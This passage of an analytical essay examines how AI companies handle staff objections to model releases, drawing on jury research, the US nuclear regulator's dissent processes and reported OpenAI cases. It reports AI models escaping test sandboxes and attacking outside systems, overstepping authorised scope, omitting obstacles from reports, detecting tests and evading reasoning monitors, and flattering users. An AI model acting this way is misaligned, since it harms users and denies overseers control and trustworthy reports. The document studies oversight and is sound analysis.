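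Most of the differences between juries and release committees make it hard to apply the jury figures to committees. Jurors are strangers who all hear the same evidence, have no stake in the verdict and never meet again. Committee members have different expertise, may have promotions or shares at stake, and will need each other's support on later releases. Needing that support could make a majority more courteous to an objector, or make the objector give up sooner. But some jurors stopped listening once they had enough votes for a verdict, even though they had less reason than a product team to want a particular result, so a company should not assume that its staff will do better.

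The burden of proof also affects how much influence a minority has. Diamond and colleagues cite simulations in which juries reliably convicted only when at least three quarters of the jurors favoured conviction at the start, but usually acquitted when half favoured acquittal. Jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, which helps a minority that has one. Objectors to a release would have a similar advantage only if the committee expected the product team to prove its case.

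American law requires more jurors to agree when an error would be more serious. State criminal verdicts must be unanimous, while 27 states allow split verdicts in civil trials, according to FindLaw. An AI company could similarly set different voting thresholds for hosted releases and open weights, depending on how serious an error would be.

### Bargaining when the majority already has the votes

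The Arizona juries also help explain what would happen in the weeks of negotiation before a supermajority vote. A majority sure of its votes will pay for changes only to avoid delay, so it becomes less willing to compromise as the vote approaches. In the earlier example, where four weeks of delay cost $4 million, it would pay at most $1 million for a change with a week left, and nothing on the last day. If the objectors are waiting for a test to finish, their bargaining power may be gone by the time the results arrive.

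A published dissent could keep some pressure on the majority until the end. Without one, the most the majority will pay for a revision is the cost of the remaining delay plus the expected cost of losing the vote. If a published dissent would cost the majority *P* when it wins, that limit rises by (1 − *f*)*P*, where *f* is its chance of losing. For example, if the majority is certain to win but a dissent would cost it $5 million through lost customers and awkward questions from regulators, it will still pay up to $5 million for a revision on the last day.

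The damage a dissent does to the company depends partly on the dissent's merits, unlike the cost of delay. A dissent that identifies an unfinished test could be very damaging if the model later causes harm, but a vague or mistaken one will probably do little damage. If only the directors see the dissent, *P* depends on whether they act on it.

The majority would then have a reason to discourage written dissents as well as a reason to answer objections. Arizona's verdict forms gave jurors a mild incentive to avoid recording a split, because a split verdict needed the signature of every juror who agreed with it, while a unanimous one needed only the foreperson's. One foreperson who disagreed with the verdict signed it as unanimous anyway, saying that one vote made no difference. A release committee should make recording a split at least as easy as recording agreement, and should not ask objectors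 to withdraw a dissent in return for concessions the plan needs anyway.

A majority that is short of votes has to negotiate, but not necessarily with the member who has the best objection. Suppose six of nine members support a release that needs seven approvals. One objector wants a clearer warning to users, another wants a stronger filter, and the third, a virologist, wants the company to finish its biosecurity tests. The easiest way to get the seventh vote is to add the warning. The release then passes 7 to 2 with the more serious objections unresolved, unless the rules separately require an answer to them.

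A minimum period of discussion prevents a majority from ending deliberation within minutes, but it cannot make the majority listen. In 2005, for example, three American states accepted a split civil verdict only after six hours of deliberation. N Street's procedure has a similar weakness, since everyone learns from the first vote, before the meetings begin, how many people the majority still needs to persuade. A release committee could delay that knowledge by having members write down their judgements and reasons separately. The secretary would circulate the reasons without saying how many members favoured release, and the committee would hold its first vote only after the product team had answered those reasons.

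## Whether staff who see a danger will object

A release procedure can handle only the objections that people raise. If the one tester who notices a danger keeps quiet, neither a duty to answer objections nor a well-chosen voting rule will help.

### The private cost of objecting

An employee who notices a problem has to weigh the possible benefit of objecting against the possible harm to themselves. Let *V* be the value to the employee of fixing the problem, *q* the chance that objecting gets it fixed, *w* the burden of the extra work and awkwardness, *r* the chance that objecting sets back their career, and *J* the harm that setback would do them. The employee gains by objecting only if *qV* is greater than *w* + *rJ*.

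Suppose an engineer would pay $100,000 to have a flaw fixed and thinks an objection has a 10% chance of success. Objecting is then worth $10,000. If preparing the objection costs the equivalent of $3,000 and carries a 5% chance of losing a promotion worth $200,000, the expected cost is $13,000, and the engineer says nothing. The engineer would object if the risk to the promotion fell to 2% or the chance of success rose to 15%. A company that routinely overrides objections therefore discourages later ones, even if it never punishes anyone, because staff expect them to fail.

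People may also keep quiet because they expect a colleague to speak, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* people see the same flaw, one objection is enough to fix it, and the harm each would suffer by objecting is 30% of the benefit each would get from the fix. If each stays silent with probability *s*, speaking and staying silent are equally attractive when *s*^(*n* − 1) = 0.3. With two people, each stays silent 30% of the time and nobody reports the flaw in 9% of cases; with nine, those figures rise to 86% and 26%.

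### How the US nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civil reactors, has had formal dissent processes for decades and has studied them repeatedly. Employees use the non-concurrence process to object to a draft document and the Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) process to object to a position the agency has adopted.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) describes how non-concurrence works. An employee assigned to write or review a document explains the objection on a form, and the employee's supervisor adds comments. The manager responsible for the document writes down what the agency will do about the objection. The approving official then signs the document or sends it back for more work. A non-concurrence does not block the document, which is supposed to keep to its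 normal schedule. According to an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), the official could sign before anyone had finished evaluating the objection if there was a "compelling reason".

The DPO process is more elaborate. The table shows the steps and time limits in the rules that NRC (2023) adopted.

| Step | What happens | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | The employee explains the disagreement, the likely consequences if the agency keeps its position, and the alternatives | 10 business days to screen it |
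| Panel | Normally three experts, including one whom the employee suggested, investigate and write a report | 75 business days |
| Decision | Normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document decides and gives reasons | 30 business days |
| Appeal | The employee can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners | 15 business days to file, then 60 for a decision |
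| Publication | The employee can ask for the file to be made public, and management decides | 10 business days |

Several of the rules protect the objector. The panel's chair normally comes from another office and can't be the objector's immediate supervisor. The panel and the objector have to agree on a summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a different question from the one the objector asked. The panel should also ignore the objector's qualifications and possible motives.

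But the panel only advises, and the person who decides usually runs the office whose position is in dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making: 18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong* describes a dispute over letting a reactor run for 62 days with a broken emergency generator. The panel found that the owner's risk assessment had unrealistically assumed that all the emergency equipment would work perfectly.

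The other weakness is delay. The target for a decision was 135 business days, more than six months, with another 77 for an appeal. The agency can act on its position in the meantime, so an AI company that copied the process would normally rule on the objection after the release. A 2000 inspector general's report, *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, had already found that some cases stayed open for years.

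### How many staff object, and what the others fear

Employees filed 28 differing professional opinions (DPOs) between 2004 and late 2014, according to NRC (2014), while the agency made hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. The agency decided 24 of these cases, and one employee withdrew theirs. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported that staff still used the two processes about ten times a year or less.

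The NRC did not report how many of the 24 decisions changed an outcome. The closest evidence is a survey of the 12 filers who still worked there. All nine who replied said that management had heard their views, and seven said that the process had added value to the final decision. These are good results, but the survey excluded filers who had left the agency, including any who left because of how it treated their objection.

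Senior managers told Harrison that the NRC would keep both processes even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. A hearing may be good for morale, but an employee who expects nothing more has little reason to take the risk of objecting.

The NRC's staff surveys show that many employees see a risk in objecting. The figures below come from an internal study of reprisal, which the agency released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

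| Question | Earlier result | 2015 result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the climate for using the DPO process favourable? | 25% yes, 40% no (1994) | Not comparable |
| Is it safe to speak up? | 45% yes (1998) | 77% yes |
| Can staff speak the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal? | 37% yes (2002) | 64% yes |
| Would you use either formal process? | Not comparable | About 62% yes, 15% no |
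| Do the formal processes harm careers? | Not comparable | About a third yes, about half unsure |

Among the 15% who would not use the processes, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. The general climate had improved a great deal by 2009 but did not improve after that, and many employees remained suspicious of the formal routes. Employees evidently feel safer raising a concern in a meeting than putting it on a form.

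It is harder to say how far the fear is justified. In a 2013 survey of Nuclear Regulatory Commission employees who had filed non-concurrences, 75% reported poor performance reviews afterwards and 63% reported exclusion from work, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Only 32% said that the agency had fully considered their views. Few people had used the process, and these are the filers' own accounts. But the inspector general had found in 2010 that several filers received lower ratings in the period right after they objected, though it could not show that the objections were the cause.

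The reprisal study found only about five formal complaints of reprisal in three years. Reprisal may have been rare, or people who feared it may also have feared complaining about it. The study concluded that the data did not establish a "chilled work environment", in which fear of speaking up is widespread. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) drew the opposite conclusion.

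The dispute may not matter much to an employee deciding whether to object. Nobody can look up the true value of *r*, so people rely on what they hear from colleagues. In 2015, a fifth of NRC staff had heard of someone who got a negative reaction in the past year for raising a differing view. The study itself argued that perceived reprisal matters as much as real reprisal because people rely on what they hear.

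Fear may also affect who objects. Of the 17 filers whom the inspector general interviewed in 2010, 11 were at or above the top ordinary pay grade. Senior staff have fewer promotions left to lose, though they may also file more objections because they review more documents. At an AI company, the people who run the tests and see the results first may be much more junior.

### Contracts, pace and departures at OpenAI

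In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left that spring because he had lost confidence in the company's handling of safety. He refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

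Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise.

A threat can deter people even if the company never carries it out. A 5% chance of losing $1.7 million is an expected loss of $85,000, far more than any other cost in the engineer's calculation. The agreements covered only criticism after leaving, but they could also deter objections inside the company, because an employee who starts a serious dispute with management has to consider that they may end up leaving. A company that can silence former staff also has less reason to fear what they will say about an objection it ignored.

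A contract can silence staff without anyone intending it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) found that some of the agency's non-disclosure agreements lacked the legally required wording about employees' right to report wrongdoing, and that staff were unaware of their rights as a result. SB 53's ban on contracts that silence risk staff will likewise help only those who know about it.

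David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left after more than three years at the company. In an October 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*, he said he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but that its pace made this next to impossible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, Robinson argued that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they emerge, and cited the Hugging Face break-in and a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent.

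On this account, Robinson left because *q* was low, and protection from retaliation would not have raised it. Delaying the release by default until someone had answered the objections might have done more. But Robinson was writing about the company's whole approach, and a narrower objection can have a better chance of succeeding. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra over test results only weeks earlier.

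Most OpenAI employees probably can't tell whether the company was right to dismiss three safety researchers that October, so even justified dismissals could make them more reluctant to object.

### Appointed critics and sincere dissenters

A company can appoint someone to object instead of waiting for volunteers. Experiments on group decisions suggest that an appointed critic is better than none, but not as good as a colleague who really disagrees.

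David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan's *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986) compared three ways for groups of business students to analyse a company's situation and recommend a strategy. In some groups, some members acted as devil's advocate and criticised the recommendation and its assumptions. In others, some members used opposite assumptions to build a rival recommendation, a method called dialectical inquiry. The remaining groups discussed the case freely until they reached consensus.

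Both methods of organised conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again. Members of a release committee make decisions together for years, so these drawbacks of organised conflict could matter more to them than to students who meet for an experiment.

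In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which a member was assigned to argue the same view. They tried three versions of the assigned role, which differed in what the others knew about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three. In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed.

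These results are compatible because Schweiger and colleagues compared assigned criticism with consensus, while Nemeth and colleagues compared it with real disagreement. A company that needs someone to argue against a release should therefore look for a person who has doubts, such as the tester whose work the launch team cut short, and protect that person. It should appoint a devil's advocate only if it finds nobody.

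A red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave or to break its safeguards, depends less on its members' sincerity, because if they get past a filter, the result is the same whether or not they privately favour the release. This suggests giving a standing critic computers and access to the model as well as a seat at the meeting. Other staff also must not use the critic's presence as an excuse to stay silent, which could easily happen when nine people are already waiting for one another to speak.

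None of these experiments put anyone's job at risk, so although they are evidence of how dissent affects a group, they provide little evidence of whether employees will dare to dissent.

### Ways to make objecting easier

**Anonymous objections** reduce *r* only if nobody can guess the author. The NRC lets an employee file a DPO through a manager who acts as a surrogate and passes messages both ways, so the panel can still ask questions. It does not accept a DPO if nobody knows who filed it. Harrison thought confidentiality impractical for non-concurrences, which only the few people working on a document can file. The same difficulty would arise if one of three people who ran a biosecurity test objected to how it ended. Anonymity would work better for a concern that hundreds of employees could have raised.

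**Requiring a written opinion from every reviewer** means that no one can stay silent, and an objector stands out less when everyone has to write something. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s give some support for this. Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. People went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time when they had to answer aloud too, but much less often when they could write their answers privately.

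The NRC's experience suggests that collecting signatures is not enough. Its reviewers have to say whether they concur with a document, yet refusing is still rare and frightening. A company could instead ask each reviewer to name the most serious remaining risk and the test most likely to reveal it. Even reviewers who favoured the release would then have to write something critical. Some would copy a standard paragraph, but a committee secretary could send those back.

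**Polling before discussion** keeps the first confident speaker from swaying the other members, but showing them the results can lead to a worse decision. *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt, 2010) found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. This also supports circulating members' written reasons without the tally.

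Protected roles need more than a ban on retaliation. The NRC has long had such a ban, but staff still feared retaliation. A company could have someone outside the objector's chain of command compare the objector's next performance rating with earlier ones, as the inspector general did in 2010, and require the manager to justify any drop. It can also reward useful objections. Six of the nine DPO filers who answered the NRC's survey had received an award. Showing staff what became of past objections may also help, since Harrison reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible.

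**Help with drafting a revised plan** may be the cheapest of these measures. The NRC expects someone who files a DPO to describe consequences and propose alternatives, but it also offers them working time and administrative and legal help. Without such help, the work can deter people from objecting, as it may have deterred the N Street newcomer who withdrew a block on learning what it involved. An AI company could lend the objector an engineer from outside the product team. If this cut the cost of the work in the earlier example from $3,000 to $1,000, and a concrete plan raised the chance of success from 10% to 15%, objecting would be worth $15,000 and cost $11,000. The engineer in that example would then speak up, even though the risk to the promotion was unchanged.

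### Whether easy objections would swamp the reviewers

Critics of these measures can reply that if objecting is easier, reviewers will receive too many weak objections to review the sound ones properly. Suppose a company receives ten objections a year, four of them sound, and has 400 hours to review them. At 40 hours each, its reviewers recognise 90% of the sound ones, or 3.6 a year. The company then makes objecting easier and receives 40 objections, eight of them sound. With ten hours for each, the reviewers recognise only 40% of the sound ones, or 3.2 a year, which is fewer than before even though twice as many arrived.

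Sorting the objections first can reverse this. If the reviewers spend an hour on each of the 40 objections and choose the 15 most serious, they have 24 hours left for each of the 15. If those include seven of the eight sound objections, and reviewers recognise 75% of sound objections in that time, they catch more than five a year.

The NRC has chosen a similar solution. Harrison found that people who filed objections mostly complained that the processes were ineffective, while the managers who ruled on the objections mostly complained that the processes were inefficient. Senior managers agreed that the agency should not restrict who could file but should deal quickly with minor or repeated issues. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group, also urged the NRC to scale its response to an issue's safety significance.

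In March 2026 the NRC began to rank each objection by safety significance and cut its targets to 11 to 15 business days for a non-concurrence and 11 to 21 for a DPO. It also told reviewers to work on nothing else until they finish. Two trial cases averaged 7.5 days, according to Nuclear News, compared with 59 in the past. Two cases are too few to show whether the faster reviews are as good, and the change came partly from a presidential order to make the agency more efficient. But a limit of about four weeks would suit an AI release much better than a limit of more than six months.

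One agency received only ten objections a year, but its managers were short of time because each case took so long, including cases they considered unimportant. Toyota lets any production-line worker pull a cord to stop the line over a suspected fault, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. Such a rule is practical only if someone can check most alarms quickly.

Sorting objections by significance is risky because the objector may be complaining about a mistaken judgement of significance. Refusing repeated objections is risky for a similar reason, since people may repeat an objection because the first answer was wrong. The product team should therefore not do the sorting. The company should also keep a list of the objections it set aside, so that after an incident it can check whether anyone had warned of it.

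## What became of objections to AI releases, 2022 to 2026

Only a few disputes over AI releases have become public in enough detail to show who objected, on what evidence, and how the company responded. Nearly all took place at OpenAI. Some employees there raised concerns internally about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Also in 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for its joint safety board with OpenAI. Later cases are better documented, though most accounts still depend on anonymous sources.

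### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

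The staff who complained objected that nobody had enough time to find out whether GPT-4o was dangerous. They did not have evidence that it was. It is unknown how they raised this inside the company, and no public account describes a written objection or a reply. OpenAI's leaders kept to the launch date. The company said afterwards that it had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its Preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the team was rethinking how it did them.

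In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that a fuller analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's safety report on the model, published that August, rated the persuasiveness of its text as "medium", just above the boundary with "low". The company's rules at the time permitted the release of a medium-risk model, so the release was probably not a mistake by the published standard. If the Journal is right, though, OpenAI could have discovered the problem before the launch by doing the fuller analysis earlier.

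Later testers do not seem to have been given more time as a result of the complaint. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers now had days to assess OpenAI's models, compared with six months for GPT-4. In the same month OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework and moved the subject to other policies.

### The update that felt "slightly off"

The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users. It praised poor ideas, encouraged anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and on 2 May published an unusually frank account of the decision to release it.

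Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They had no measurement to support this, because OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for flattery. The update had passed the standard evaluations, and people who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI went with these results over the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

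The testers were in much the same position as the virologist who is uneasy about a model but has no data. In this case the objection was already part of the review, and the people deciding considered it, but they gave it too little weight because the company had not measured what worried the testers. The favourable trial was also poor evidence against their concern, since users may well enjoy flattery at first.

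OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the quantitative results looked good. It also promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for flattery, and offer some users an optional early trial.

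This is the clearest public case of an overruled objection changing a company's procedure, but OpenAI made the change only after millions of people had seen that the testers were right. The rule doesn't specify how strong an impression has to be, how many testers must share it, or who decides. Testers who have the same impression of the next model can make a stronger argument for a delay than before, but they still can't require one.

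### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. This release decision concerned users and safeguards more than a new model. The launch was originally planned for December but was delayed into 2026.

The company's outside advisers on well-being opposed the plan, according to The Wall Street Journal. They worried about users becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot and about children getting access. The Journal also reported that OpenAI's system for estimating age had at one stage classified about 12% of minors as adults, which would have given them access.

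Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president for product policy, had also told colleagues she opposed the plan, partly because she doubted OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. According to the Journal, the company told her it was for sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

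Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but her dismissal could have discouraged other objectors whatever the real reason for it.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the adult mode indefinitely. The company said it first wanted to study the long-term effects of such conversations. That reason addresses the advisers' concern about dependence, so their objection may have succeeded. But OpenAI might have dropped the product without any safety objection, since its leaders were also telling staff to concentrate on the main business and investors reportedly had doubts. It is not known who made the decision or whether anyone replied to the advisers point by point.

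### Two emails about monitoring

The most serious known warning from OpenAI's staff was about how models were tested before release. Some months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to be done as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman. The reporters had seen messages between the employees and the executives.

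On this account, the executives answered the employees by citing the schedule. They did not argue that the monitoring was adequate or that better monitoring would not help. The investigation does not identify which executives replied, but employees said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved.

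OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and pointed out that the company had slowed some of its development. His reply described OpenAI's general policy but did not explain why these two people got the answer they did.

After the break-in, OpenAI expanded its monitoring system and replayed the recorded activity through it. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This supports the two employees and suggests that better monitoring might have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI expanded the system knowing what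 had gone wrong, so the replay was an easier test than the original events. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, and in late June OpenAI staff had noticed suspicious activity but did not stop the test.

The new system has since had one real trial. In September a model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

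The importance of the emails can also be overstated, because the danger was not unique to the company that ignored these two people. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models also escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Times that very bad security and sloppy training had made OpenAI's case worse, but that he thought the other companies were not much better.

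After the break-in, OpenAI took many of the steps it might have taken in response to the emails. It tightened its isolated test environments, network access and permissions across its research systems, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported, and extended monitoring to all its frontier reinforcement learning and all its evaluations. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A written warning that executives dismissed would be useful evidence on whether they could have foreseen the attack.

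Applying any of the four views of release procedure only at launch would have been too late to catch this objection, because the harm happened during a test, before anybody had to decide about a release. But the executives gave the planned release as their reason for not acting. A company can therefore override an objection because of a planned launch months before its release committee meets, and the committee may never hear of it.

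People outside OpenAI had similar trouble with its reporting channels. In July the security firm Hacktron told the company that it had found a way into its systems. Stuckey replied that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. His report stalled in the official programme, and OpenAI fixed the flaw only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

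### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. WXXI News' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers.

The evidence came from internal tests comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with earlier versions. The model was less reliable in telling users what it had done, and it sometimes pursued a task without asking permission, even using outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It was also more persistent. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. Tests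 cannot settle how much overstepping to accept in exchange for greater persistence.

The decision had a commercial cost. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that it came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and on the same day that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5. But OpenAI also had more reason than usual to be seen holding something back. AI executives were to meet President Trump the next day, a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue agents for that week, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got past its internet restrictions. These circumstances do not make the safety concern any less real, but they make the case weaker evidence of what OpenAI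 would do under less scrutiny.

OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the decline and to train the underlying model further with reinforcement learning. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after the announcement. Customers got a new Astra 17 to 47 days later than under the October plan. Even if GPT-6.1 had been safe enough to release, the harm from blocking it would have been a delay of a few weeks.

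#### Whether the second model answered the objections to the first

GPT-6.1 faced two objections, one about staying within scope and one about honest reporting. The published evidence on GPT-6.2 is mixed on the first and discouraging on the second. According to OpenAI's summary, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of long tasks with tools, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Such omissions are a form of misreporting, which was one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1.

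GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1 on both points. The summary compares it with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI does not seem to have published the withheld model's scores. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the extra training solved the problem, reduced it, or left it at a level the company decided to accept. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, includes a section on "blocker deception", so the company did at least examine and disclose a behaviour of this kind.

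GPT-6 Astra is also a disputed standard. OpenAI said it was better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But on the day OpenAI announced its decision about GPT-6.1, the British government's AI Security Institute published conflicting evidence. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). If those simulations are more reliable than OpenAI's description, a model that matches GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorised scope has not met a high standard.

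Test scores may also be getting less informative. GPT-6.2 showed more signs than GPT-6 of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argued that if a newer model is more aware of testing but scores about the same, OpenAI is losing ground. That goes further than the evidence, because a model can detect a test without behaving differently. But a sceptical reviewer could reasonably have asked for tests that the model was less likely to detect.

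OpenAI did change the conditions of release. It adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests, after finding that users could trick the model more easily than before. It also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and restricted the more permissive settings for cybersecurity work to a smaller approved group. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI seems to have addressed some of the concern about the model's behaviour with controls around the model. Such controls can be a good answer to an objection about unauthorised actions, but they do less for a user when the model wrongly reports that a task went smoothly.

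#### Whether anyone formally objected

No public account of either decision mentions a formal objection, a vote, a dissent within the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or a demand from the board's safety committee. The researchers' concerns may have reached management as ordinary test results. Jain spoke for the company, but OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision or whether anyone argued for releasing the model.

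Jain's reasons fit the rule OpenAI adopted after the flattery episode, under which deception and unreliability can block a launch. Jain's published statement did not mention the rule, however, so it is unclear whether the rule influenced the decision. The hold did not cover every GPT-6.1 model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra among those for its deployed models. The limited hold may have been justified, since a sibling model can behave differently, but the announcement does not explain how the company decided which models to hold.

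### What staff told Axios in November 2026

About a week after that release, the dispute had moved to unreleased models. Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too …*, some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

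Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also reported a proposal to keep the strongest models for internal use, or to offer them only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are …* reported that several employees feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and felt that the executives had become "out of touch" with how severe the risks were.

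OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Canceling a public launch addresses only part of the objection if the company's own staff and agents go on using the model.

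These interviews are good evidence that the worry is widespread among people close to the work, but much weaker evidence about procedure. The accounts do not link the complaints to a particular release decision or include who heard them and what those people replied. Two dozen sources at companies with thousands of employees may also not be typical. Still, it is significant that so many of them went to a reporter, which people seldom do if they expect a good answer at work.

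### The disputes that nobody hears about

How each dispute became public affects what can be learned from it.

| Case | How people objected | Result | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Complaints about rushed tests, by an unknown route | Launch on schedule | Anonymous sources spoke to newspapers |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' comments during the launch review | Release, then withdrawal | OpenAI explained its mistake after users noticed the flattery |
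| Adult mode, 2025 to 2026 | Advice from an outside council, and an executive's arguments to colleagues | Delay, then an indefinite hold | Newspapers reported the dispute and the dismissal |
| Monitoring during tests, 2026 | Emails to top executives | Tests continued without added protocols | Reporters saw the messages after the break-ins |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Researchers' concerns and poor test results | No release | A newspaper reported the decision and OpenAI confirmed it |
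| Unreleased models, 2026 | Interviews with Axios | No known decision | Axios published the interviews |

In every case, the dispute became public because of something unusual, such as a visible failure, a dismissal, a cancelled product or an employee willing to talk to the press. If a tester raised an objection and the product team ran another test that satisfied the tester within days, no newspaper would report it, and the company would have little reason to. This may be the most common way for an objection to end, and a good procedure should lead to it.

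The resulting bias can be large. A company might receive 40 serious objections, settle 30 on their merits and override ten. If one of the settled disputes and three of the overrides became public, the company would appear to outsiders to override three in four objections, when the actual share is one in four.

The public record can also make a company look better than it is. A second company might override 30 of its 40 objections and act on the other ten. If contracts and company culture keep all but one of the overrides secret, and the company announces three of the launches it held back, its public record will show three good decisions and one bad one. The first company will look much worse than the second, although it treats objections far better.

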